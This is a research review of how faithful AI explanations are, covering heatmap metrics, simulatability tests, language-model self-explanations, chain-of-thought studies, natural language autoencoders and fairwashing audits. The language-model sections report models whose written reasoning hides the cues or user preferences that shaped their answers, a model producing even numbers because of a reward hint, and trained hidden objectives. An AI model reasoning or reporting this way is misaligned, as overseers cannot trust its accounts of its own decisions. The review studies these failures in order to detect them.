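In removal tests, researchers infer what mattered from changes in the output. If they instead control what a model learns, for example by generating images by fixed rules, they can know in advance what a correct explanation should contain. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, using the kind of images found in tests of human visual reasoning. They could work out the correct heatmaps only for very simple models, and the results were a poor guide to what they found with more complex models and data.

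Planting a cue in real photographs is less artificial. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, placed every bird in their training data against a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest. The network then sorted empty backgrounds into sky and forest with 97 per cent accuracy, so it had learned to use them. A faithful heatmap should therefore highlight the background.

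The researchers used the structural similarity index to compare heatmaps from 15 methods with two versions of the correct heatmap. The first version spread importance evenly over the background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which had performed best under ROAR, scored only 0.06 and 0.08. The second version weighted the background by each method's own heatmap of the empty scene. Every method scored at least 0.78 against this version, and VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared scored highest. These two methods probably concentrate importance on a few pixels, so their maps look nothing like an evenly filled background. Researchers who know which cue a model uses still have to decide what a correct heatmap of it looks like.

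Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether people would act on such heatmaps. They asked 54 participants to imagine being quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants rated whether they would recommend each model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). With gradient and SmoothGrad heatmaps, the median rating was 4 for a normal model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the background-reliant model's heatmaps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. Participants rejected a model trained with wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because of its predictions.

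The researchers in this experiment knew which cue to look for, but a developer usually doesn't. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag in the corner. Could explanations alert her to this?

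The researchers planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class. In one dataset of hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on the images of children who had not reached puberty. To check that a model relied on a cue, they took images that it had assigned to other classes, added the cue, and counted how often it switched to the planted class. They called a model spurious if it switched more than 85 per cent of the time, and normal if it did so less than 10 per cent of the time for all three cues. They then made three comparisons:

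| Situation | Comparison | Result for attribution methods |
|---|---|---|
| The user knows the cue | The spurious model's heatmaps for images with the cue, against the correct map | They reveal tags and stripes, but are less effective for blur |
| The user does not know the cue and has only images without it | The spurious model's heatmaps, against a normal model's | They give no conclusive warning |
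| The model does not rely on the cue | A normal model's heatmaps for images with the cue, against the spurious model's | They are prone to false alarms |

The lack of warning in the middle row does not necessarily make the heatmaps unfaithful. When an image has no tag to highlight, a heatmap can correctly show what influenced the prediction and still leave the engineer unaware of the model's worst fault. False alarms, however, misdescribe the model. Clark and colleagues found the same problem in their watermark experiment.

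Adebayo and colleagues found similar results in a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They told one group about possible spurious cues but not the other. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, the training images that had most influenced a prediction, scores for concepts such as "stripes", or no explanation. None of the explanations helped the uninformed group detect the problem. In the informed group, only the concept scores helped, and only for visible cues. The researchers therefore recommend using heatmaps to check a specific suspicion, by choosing images that contain the suspected cue and requesting heatmaps for the class it might favour.

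*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It argues that some post hoc explanations may be effective even for unknown cues, and proposes a measure that works for all types of explanation. But even if the explanations of a model that relies on spurious cues differ measurably from those of a normal model, that may not help an engineer who has only one model.

### Can people predict the model's next output?

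A more direct test is to have people predict what the model will do. Researchers call this simulatability, and Hase and Bansal (2020), among others, have tested it. Participants study a set of inputs with the model's outputs, then predict its outputs for new inputs. Some participants also receive explanations. If this group predicts 70 per cent of the new outputs correctly and the others predict 60 per cent, the explanations improved accuracy by 10 percentage points. The comparison group is necessary because people can learn a lot from examples alone.

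The explanations must not reveal the answers. If the explanation for an applicant reads "with an income of £45,000, we would have approved the loan", participants can tell that the model refused her without having learned anything about how it treats other applicants. One solution is to show explanations only while participants study the earlier cases.

The available results are not encouraging. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo and colleagues) cites an experiment by Alqaraawi and colleagues (2020) in which LRP heatmaps improved people's understanding of an image classifier but were of limited use for predicting its outputs on new images. The 2022 paper on spurious cues cites a large study by Nguyen and colleagues in which attributions were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) cites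 several sources, including Hase and Bansal, for the finding that people struggle to judge the value of explanations.

A simulatability test can detect both kinds of quasi-explanation but cannot distinguish between them. Participants may predict badly because the explanation misdescribes the model, or because they do not understand the explanation's terms. Researchers could separate these causes by asking participants what the explanation means before asking them to make predictions.

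Good predictions do not prove faithfulness either. Someone who memorised the surrogate formula that used age and address would predict the model's output perfectly for people like those in the data, and would be wrong only for a new combination, such as a 30-year-old in the east. A good test should therefore include altered inputs for which the explanation and plausible alternatives give different predictions.

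### When the measures disagree

The tests can give opposite verdicts on the same method. Integrated gradients is a striking example:

| Test | Result for integrated gradients |
|---|---|
| Deletion on two ImageNet networks, by Zhang and McMillan | Best of 16 methods and variants |
| Insertion on the same networks | Worst of the 16 |
| ROAR, by Hooker and colleagues | Worse than a random ranking |
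| Planted backgrounds, compared with an evenly filled background, by Adebayo and colleagues | Closest match of 15 methods |

This is partly because deletion and insertion test the network on different images. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that deletion starts from the original photograph, while insertion starts from a baseline such as a black image, where the network may behave quite differently. Sharp maps tend to do well on deletion, and maps that cover a wider area on insertion. The paper argues for deletion because it stays closer to the image being explained. However, the scattered gaps that deletion leaves can also disrupt a network that was not trained on such images, so a good deletion score may partly reflect this disruption.

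Tomsett and colleagues examined the measures themselves, using one network, 10,000 small photographs, four attribution methods and an edge detector. When they removed the highest-scoring pixels first and replaced them with the average colour, gradient × input came top, but SHAP did when they used random colours instead. If the scores are right, removing the lowest-scoring pixels first should barely change the output. This test reversed the ranking, and the edge detector did best even though it does not use the network. Edge detectors give low scores to large areas of flat colour, and replacing such areas with the average colour removes little that helps identify an object.

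The rankings also varied from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

where Dₒ is how much the images disagree about the ranking of methods and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings are no more consistent than chance. Researchers often regard anything below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the experiment was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, whose ranking was more consistent than those of the real attribution methods. A method that wins on average may therefore do badly on the next image.

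Different measures of faithfulness also agreed only weakly. One measure changes single pixels and checks whether the effects match the pixels' scores. Its correlation with the measure that starts by removing the highest-scoring pixels ranged from 0.00 to 0.34 across the attribution methods and the edge detector. Tomsett and colleagues stress that these figures come from one model and one task, so they show only that the measures can be unreliable.

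The field has not settled on a standard set of measures since then. In their review, Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications on automatic evaluation of explanations and sorted their measures into 41 groups. With so many measures to choose from, developers of a new method could easily report only those that favour it.

Attribution methods also disagree with each other. Sarpong and Commey cite a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind each method. Evaluation measures rest on assumptions too, so a deletion score means little unless the researchers also report what replaced the pixels, and in what order and how many at a time they were replaced.

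Averaging measures that disagree is not a good solution, because they often test different things. A developer who wants to know what her current network responds to should test that network without retraining it. She can try several replacement colours and compare each result with those from a random ranking and an edge detector. Retraining is better if she wants to know which features any new model would need. If she is worried about shortcuts, she can plant one in a copy of her data, train a model on it, and see whether colleagues who do not know about the shortcut can find it from the explanations.

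Tomsett and colleagues recommend using several measures, not just one, and investigating why they differ. If changing the replacement colour changes which method scores better, the developer has no good evidence that either is better. Because rankings vary so much between images, a hospital that needs to explain one scan should test the heatmap for that scan, whatever the method's average score.

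## Can a language model's account of itself be trusted?

Language models can explain their answers in everyday language, so people rarely have trouble with the terms. Suppose a bank asks a model to review a loan application, and it recommends refusal with the explanation that the applicant's debts are too high for her income. The loan officer understands this explanation at once, so it is not a quasi-explanation in the narrow sense, but it is still one in the broad sense if something else led to the recommendation.

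Developers train a language model to continue human-written text, and then to give responses that people find coherent and helpful. Both steps favour explanations that sound like a person's, and neither compares an explanation with the calculation behind the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg's text generator, which learned from human explanations to supply reasons for another model's decisions, had the same weakness. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues add in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that language models tend to agree with their users, which makes users more likely to accept the explanation.

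Herrewijnen and colleagues also argue that a model has no access to the internal process that produced its answer. This claim may be too strong. While a model writes, it can draw on internal values it calculated when it read the question, so some of the relevant information is available in principle. But ordinary training does not require the model to use that information when explaining itself.

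People can also give unreliable accounts of themselves. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the faces, and many participants then gave reasons for choosing the one they had rejected. The experimenters could detect the error because they had recorded the original choice. There is no such record of a language model's reasons, so researchers have to change the input or the model's internal values and see whether the explanation still fits.

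An unfaithful explanation can still contain a good argument. If a model suggests a diagnosis and cites three symptoms, a doctor can check whether the symptoms support it. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend treating self-explanations this way. The doctor then learns something about the patient, but not why the model suggested the diagnosis.

### Before and after the answer

Chain-of-thought reasoning can influence a model's answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards, because the model writes the reasoning first and takes its earlier steps as input as it continues. A model that multiplies 17 by 24 in writing may need the written intermediate results to reach the answer.

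A language model's answer does not always depend on the reasoning it writes out. Šekrst and Geld cite experiments from 2023 in which Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted errors into it, and the answer often stayed the same. Asking a model for its reasons before it answers can also change the answer, in which case the reasons explain a different decision from the one it would otherwise have made.

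In 2023, Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's written reasoning can omit what influenced its answer. They added biasing cues to prompts, such as a suggestion that a particular option was correct. Models followed the cues, but their written reasoning gave other reasons for the answers. In 2025, Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, and found that these models also used hints without mentioning them.

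Another Anthropic study from 2025 compared a model's explanation of its arithmetic with its internal calculation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers, one part of the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it got the answer, the model described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had probably learned this description from human text, but had learned to add in a different way.

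### What the reasoning of 2026 models leaves out

Newer models still leave out such influences, and how often depends on where the cue appears. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 models with publicly available weights and up to 1.6 trillion parameters. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees, and the model receives material showing that the user is liberal or conservative. The material is either a plain summary of the user's views or evidence the model must infer them from, such as emails. It appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as one that retrieves the user's emails.

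The researchers counted how often the answer followed the user's preference, and how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. A passing mention of the user's politics was not enough. The rate of unrecorded tailoring is then

share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision).

If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning leaves out the decision in 40 per cent of those, the rate is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

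Across all the models, between 43 and 58 per cent of answers followed the preference, depending on how the model received the cue. Every model recorded the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user, and less often when the model had to infer the preference. The gap in recording rates between user messages and tool results ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. OLMo seldom followed cues from tools, so it still rarely tailored an answer without recording it. All 15 models did so more often with tool results than with user messages, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

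These figures are better for comparing conditions than for estimating how often a model's reasoning is unfaithful. Each question has only two sides, so some answers would match the user's preference by chance. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by excluding cases in which the model took a firm position without any cue. The rates also depend on which language model judges the reasoning. A second judge found more recorded decisions for every model, although it ranked the models similarly.

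Telling models to name the source of every relevant piece of information did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap in the rate of unrecorded tailoring between tool results and user messages for seven models and widened it for four. In four of those seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the rate rose for user messages. Longer reasoning reduced unrecorded tailoring in the two GPT-OSS models but had little effect on DeepSeek V4 Pro.

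### A positive case

Tests with planted cues work only if the model follows the cue. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that models follow cues less often as they improve, which makes the tests less informative. They quote Anthropic's statement in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 documentation that the company had no viable dedicated evaluations of reasoning faithfulness. Gema and colleagues' results show that cues can still reveal omissions by recent open-weight models, but a test without planted cues would be useful.

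Mayne and colleagues use a simulatability test, with language models in place of human participants. For example, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether he has heart disease and explains its decision. The researchers then choose another patient from the same dataset who differs in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. A second language model, the predictor, sees the first patient, the original model's answer and the new patient. It predicts the original model's answer for the new patient twice, once without the explanation and once with it. Finally, the researchers ask the original model about the new patient.

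Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If a predictor is right 80 per cent of the time without explanations and 86 per cent with them, the normalised gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30 per cent. A score of 100 per cent means the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative score means they made predictions worse.

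The experiment covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets on subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations improved accuracy. Averaged over five predictors, the gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent when normalised. Using the models' chain-of-thought reasoning in place of their explanations led to the same conclusion.

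Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model may give different answers to the same question. Even a predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have achieved a normalised gain of only 77.8 per cent. Qwen3-32B's explanations achieved 35.6 per cent, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100 per cent.

A sensible explanation might help a predictor even if it has no special connection with the model. To check this, the researchers replaced each self-explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer:

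| Model family | Normalised gain with the model's own explanation | With another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Self-explanations did better in every model family, which Mayne and colleagues take as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. But the difference is small, since explanations from a model that knew only the question and the answer provided about nine-tenths of the gain. The self-explanations were therefore useful mostly because they gave a reasonable account of why any capable model might give that answer.

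Some explanations were also much worse than average. Between 5 and 15 per cent were highly misleading, meaning that they led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The rate was 15.1 per cent for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 6.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, on the stated principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men, although anyone who believed its stated principle would have predicted that it would continue.

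Explanations helped least on these moral dilemmas, where the normalised gain averaged 6.0 per cent, compared with 42.8 per cent for predictions of diabetes. The models' explanations did not generally seem to hide social bias, however. When models predicted people's incomes, changing a person's education or occupation was more likely to expose a misleading explanation than changing their sex, race or age.

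### Why both results can hold

A cue test checks whether an explanation mentions a particular influence, while a prediction test checks whether the reasons it gives help to predict the model's output in similar cases. Suppose a loan officer adds "I'd refuse this one" to an application. The model recommends refusal, and its explanation is that the applicant's debts are too high. If lower debts would have changed the recommendation, the explanation helps to predict the model's recommendations on similar applications with the same remark. If removing the remark would also have changed the recommendation, the explanation fails the cue test because it omits the remark, even though it is right about the debts.

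Neither test examines the internal calculation. The schoolbook description of addition predicts the model's output for every sum it gets right, because both methods give the same total, but it is a false account of how the model computes that total. A user who only wants to predict the model's output may not mind, but a developer investigating why the model sometimes adds wrongly would look for a carrying step that the model doesn't use.

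Both tests also need to be repeated. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that language models can give different outputs for the same prompt and even removing a comma can change an answer. A single changed answer after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited part mattered.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collects 30 responses to each version of a prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining code that included a function with two inputs called "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 responses, it misstated the range of numbers the function could return. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30. This is good evidence that the names caused the mistake, although it does not show how they did so inside the network.

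### Turning internal activity into text

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) produces an explanation from the model's internal activity instead of asking the model for one. At each word or part of a word, a language model computes a long list of numbers called an activation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) translate activations into English using two modified copies of the model, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a short description. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.

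Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. The score is

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the mean activation. If the average squared error is 3 for the reconstructions and 10 for someone who always guesses the mean, the score is 0.7. The NLAs in the paper reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can score well without being readable, so the researchers first trained both copies on summaries Claude had written of the preceding text, and added a penalty for drifting from that style. Without this initial training, some early versions produced garbled text even as their scores rose.

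The descriptions can contain information that the model does not report. When Claude Opus 4.6 began a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the NLA's description at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit", the word that would complete the rhyme. The researchers replaced "rabbit" and related words in the description with "mouse" and matching words, reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. In separate tests, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that the small model Qwen3-8B was usually better at dating a book from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself, so the activations apparently contained information that the model could not report directly.

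But NLA descriptions also contain invented details. For the NLA trained on Claude Opus 4.6, about 64 per cent of claims about a text's theme were accurate, compared with 28 per cent of claims about particular people or things and 24 per cent of claims about other details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and checking any resulting hypothesis with other methods.

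### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstruction score cannot show whether a description explains anything. In their example, the first half of a description lists words that activate a state, such as "sorry", and the second half is a claim that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The first half may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. If so, deleting the second half would not change the score, and replacing it with a false claim about what the state does might not change it either.

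An experiment with a small model suggests that a natural language autoencoder (NLA) can score well on reconstruction even when its descriptions are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* compared an NLA trained normally with one that started from deliberately false descriptions. The normal NLA reached a reconstruction score of 0.70 and the other reached 0.68, although 99.3 per cent of the second one's claims were still false after training. Even in the normal NLA, the share of accurate claims fell from 21 to 7.6 per cent during reconstruction training.

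The false descriptions may have worked because they usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA that started from descriptions of only the end of the text scored 0.67, so a few correct details may be enough. The false claims may also have varied with the text in ways that the reconstructor could learn. The experiment used an older model and relatively little data. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 made far more accurate claims but had a lower reconstruction score of 0.61, which also suggests that the score is a poor measure of accuracy.

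The rhyme experiment is better evidence, because the researchers changed the model's internal state and its output changed as the description implied. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal connection, but argue that the description of the state can still be in doubt. They discuss another experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, in which Claude Opus 4.6 gave even numbers when asked for odd ones because its instructions hinted that even numbers would be rewarded. When the researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the NLA's description and altered the activation to match, the model gave more odd numbers. The state could be a belief about the reward, as the researchers suggest, but it could also represent the instructions or a tendency towards even numbers, since the change would have the same effect in all three cases.

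Descriptions of a state also seem to explain little about why the model behaves as it does. Karvonen and colleagues gave a strong language model, Claude Opus 4.8, a transcript and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked whether the edit would change the original model's behaviour. Access to an NLA did not improve its predictions, nor did access to sparse autoencoders or to a method that answers questions about activations. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but when the edit did change the behaviour, they stated that one caused the other in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

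NLAs have done better in tests where researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such training leaves unusual content in the activations, which stands out because nothing in the prompt accounts for it. The cause of ordinary behaviour is usually something in the prompt, so finding it in a description does not show that it was the cause.

### Training for faithfulness

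The simplest improvement to NLAs is to reward accurate claims. Bazzani and Mossing added a short final phase of training in which a language model checked each description against the text, rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. The share of accurate claims rose substantially. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague, presumably because vague claims are harder to disprove.

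The descriptions became more faithful only about what the text contained. Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether NLA descriptions could reveal that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They showed Qwen3-8B thirty questions with a black square beside the correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square to see whether its answer changed. None of their improvements, including the reward for accuracy, made the descriptions better at revealing the hint's influence. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

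Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, change the reconstruction task instead. They found that standard training makes descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds unsupported details. Their version rewards descriptions for distinguishing between distributions of possible activations as well as for rebuilding a single activation. In three families of models, it kept the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth in unsupported claims and badly written text. This improves faithfulness as well as readability, although it is again easier to check whether the text supports a description than whether a claim about causes is true.

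Researchers have tried training models for counterfactual consistency in their written reasoning. They plant a cue, remove it to see whether the answer changes, and train the model to mention the cue only when it changed the answer. This rewards faithfulness rather than reasoning that sounds good. But the benefit may be confined to planted cues. Karvonen and colleagues report that a method developed by Hase and Potts improved results by 35 percentage points in tests with hints, but by only 2 points on more general benchmark questions.

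Other researchers train models to describe their own computations more directly. Karvonen and colleagues report that two other groups, Li and colleagues and Guo and colleagues, trained models to predict whether their answer would change if a cue were removed from the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues extended this to ordinary behaviour. They used a language model to find unexpected responses in real conversations and test possible causes by editing the prompts, then trained models on the results. For example, a model might see its own explanation of some code and have to predict whether renaming the code's inputs would change the explanation.

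The trained models became much better at predicting the effects of edits they had not seen, including edits to a different kind of conversation and the removal of hints. They did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the transcript. Their yes-or-no statements about their own behaviour were therefore more faithful, but the improvement does not seem to come from introspection. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and about each other, and each learned to predict the other as well as the other predicted itself. Li and colleagues had found an advantage for self-prediction in tests with hints, and Mayne and colleagues found a small one without any special training, so it remains an open question whether models use introspection to predict their own behaviour.

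Training models to give full explanations was less successful. After training on the explanations from these investigations, a 397-billion-parameter model correctly judged whether a hint had influenced its answer 68 per cent of the time, up from 59 per cent, but the 8-billion-parameter model did not improve. On ordinary behaviour, the new explanations helped weak predictors and misled strong ones, because they made specific, confident claims about what would change the behaviour, and many of these were wrong. The smaller model's explanations in particular show little sign of having become more faithful, and the added detail may have made them more plausible.

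### Checking a statement against an intervention

A user can test a model's explanation without training the model. If a language model attributes a loan refusal to the applicant's debts, the bank can lower the debts in the application, run the model several times and compare the recommendations with those for the original. It should also try changes that the explanation implies would make no difference, such as removing the loan officer's remark. These tests show which statements about the model's behaviour are true, but they don't make its explanations more faithful. Each of Karvonen and colleagues' automated investigations tries 5 to 15 edits and costs about $1 to $2.

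Testing a claim about a model's internal states requires changing the model's internals. Šekrst and Geld give an example from earlier research by Anthropic, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Researchers found internal activity that appeared to represent Texas and replaced it with activity for California. This test could have shown the explanation to be wrong, but the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin", as it should if the activity represented the state.

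Šekrst and Geld propose a similar check for NLAs. An analyst would change one claim in a description and see whether the reconstructed activation changes. If the reconstruction stays the same, the reconstruction score doesn't support that claim. If it changes, the analyst can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and see whether the model behaves as it should if the claim is true. They recommend that reports separate claims about what a state does from the words that identify it, and label any of these claims that have not passed such a test as hypotheses. They also want reports to include the rate of false claims about the text, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims that nobody can check.

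## What if the party that explains has reason to mislead?

A bank that edits applications to test its own model wants to know how the model behaves. When it explains a refusal to an applicant, it also has to consider that she can use the explanation against it in court if it points to discrimination. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call such settings adversarial because the two sides have opposing interests. In cooperative settings, such as debugging a model or designing a skin cancer tool with doctors, everyone wants the most informative explanation.

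People learn to trust a human expert over many exchanges, and an expert who gives false reasons risks losing that trust. Bordt and colleagues point out that this incentive may be missing when there is only one exchange. An applicant refused by a bank, for example, may never deal with it again.

### What the lender gets to choose

The bank does not have to lie. Several explanations can fit one decision equally well, and the bank controls most of what determines which one the applicant sees. Bordt and colleagues illustrate this mainly with small public datasets:

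| The bank's choice | What Bordt and colleagues report |
|---|---|
| Which counterfactual to show | In a dataset of German loan applicants with 20 features, each person had more than 100. |
| Which model to use | For a typical applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another. |
| Which method to use | For one prediction about a person's income, SHAP gave age a large score, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked capital gains highest. |
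| Which settings to use | LIME's scores depend on how many altered copies it makes and how quickly their weight falls with distance. |
| Which people to compare the applicant with | In an artificial example, a different comparison group moved almost the whole SHAP score from one feature to another. |

The comparison group affects which of an applicant's features stand out. Someone with a low income and average debts stands out for her income among all applicants, but for her debts among low earners if most of them owe less.

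Each of these choices can be reasonable, so an outsider would find it hard to object to any of them. Research has also shown that a provider can make common explanation methods hide a model's use of a sensitive feature, such as race or sex.

### One true reason shown, another withheld

Cherry-picking needs no technical skill. Suppose a bank's model adds up points and approves anyone with at least 45:

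points = income in thousands of pounds, plus 15 for a man.

A woman who earns £30,000 gets 30 points, so the model rejects her. She would have had 45 points if she had earned £45,000, or if she had been a man with her present income (30 + 15). The bank tells her the counterfactual about income but not the one about sex.

Testing the bank's statement about income would not reveal the problem. Someone would have to change the sex on her application and run the model again, which she cannot do herself. She might learn something by comparing her letter with that of a man who earns £25,000 and was also refused. His letter would say that he needed only £30,000. But with dozens of features, two applicants are rarely similar enough for such a comparison to prove much.

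An examiner who can run the model is in a much better position. Bordt and colleagues advise her to ignore the bank's explanations and test the decisions directly. She could submit each application twice, changing only the applicant's sex, or compare approval rates for men and women on data she has chosen. She should do both, because a model that infers sex from other details might pass the first test and still treat the groups differently. Bordt and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet know how much an examiner can establish with such tests.

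Access to the source code and training data would let someone challenging a bank's explanation rule out crude manipulation of the explanation method. But they still could not show that the bank had picked the wrong explanation from among the valid ones, because there is no agreed standard for which one is right.

### Comparing a surrogate's errors between groups

Sometimes a company keeps its model secret and gives the auditor a surrogate model instead. In *Washing The Unwashable*, Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) propose FRAUD-Detect, a statistical check for surrogates that make an unfair model look fair. The auditor needs the customers' data, the company's decisions and the surrogate's predictions, but not access to the model itself.

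Suppose the model approved 40 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men. The auditor considers two possible surrogates, each of which agrees with the model in 172 of the 200 cases:

| | Honest surrogate: women | Honest surrogate: men | Misleading surrogate: women | Misleading surrogate: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves, of those the model approved | 33 of 40 (83%) | 53 of 60 (88%) | 38 of 40 (95%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
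| Approves, of those the model refused | 7 of 60 (12%) | 7 of 40 (18%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| Total approvals | 40 | 60 | 50 | 50 |

Overall agreement is 86 per cent for both, so it cannot tell them apart. But the misleading surrogate can only make the totals equal by erring in women's favour and against men. FRAUD-Detect measures how much the pattern of errors differs between the groups:

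D = Σ wᵢ ln(wᵢ / mᵢ).

Here the wᵢ are the two rates for women in the table and the two corresponding rates of refusal. The mᵢ are the same rates for men. D is about 0.03 for the honest surrogate and 0.23 for the misleading one. The auditor raises the alarm if D exceeds a threshold.

The threshold is hard to choose because a stricter one catches more misleading surrogates but also makes it more likely that a company will be accused when its surrogate is merely inaccurate. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues tested whether a company that knew about the check could get around it. For one model of the COMPAS data, the rate of favorable predictions differed between two groups by 21.4 percentage points. A surrogate could show no gap and escape detection with a threshold of 0.2, but with a threshold of 0.1 the smallest gap it could show undetected was 10.7 points.

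Unintentional errors can also hide unfairness. If, in both groups, a surrogate approves 85 per cent of the people the model approved and 15 per cent of those it refused, it will approve 43 of the women and 57 of the men. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 14, yet D is zero because the error rates are the same for both groups. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that some understatement of this kind is unavoidable when an imperfect surrogate imitates an unfair model.

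The check is easy to run, but it covers only one definition of fairness, equal approval rates, and only surrogates for the whole model. An auditor with this data can also see the 40 and 60 approvals without a surrogate. The check adds evidence about whether the company's explanation hid the difference.

It also assumes that the decisions in the auditor's data are the ones customers really received. *Mitigating fairwashing using Two-Source Audits* (2023) examines audits that compare a company's official interface with data collected elsewhere, and finds that the auditor can easily detect manipulation if she knows how closely the two sources should agree. Without that knowledge, she has to rely on the interface and has no defence.

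### What an auditor can learn from explanations alone

Customers could instead pool the decisions and explanations they have received and ask an auditor or a charity to check them. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many decisions and explanations the auditor would need. It treats a local explanation as a simple rule and the region where the rule should hold. For example, a bank might say that it refuses people with incomes between £28,000 and £32,000 and debts between £9,000 and £11,000. If the auditor finds ten other applicants in that region and the bank approved three of them, the rule appears to be wrong about 30 per cent of the time. The auditor sets a limit, such as 20 per cent, and estimates what share of the bank's explanations have error rates above it.

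This works only if other applicants fall within the region. If the region covers one applicant in 1,000, a collection of 10,000 cases will contain about ten. If it covers one in a million, the collection will probably contain none, and the bank could have made the rule up. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, in the worst case, the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the share of applicants covered by the smallest region. They also describe an audit whose required number of cases grows at about this rate, so auditing is feasible when the regions are large.

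The region an explanation covers can become extremely small as the number of features grows. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the data lie on three nested spheres and the model puts the middle sphere in a different class from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers no more than 3^(1 − d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that limit is less than one case in a billion.

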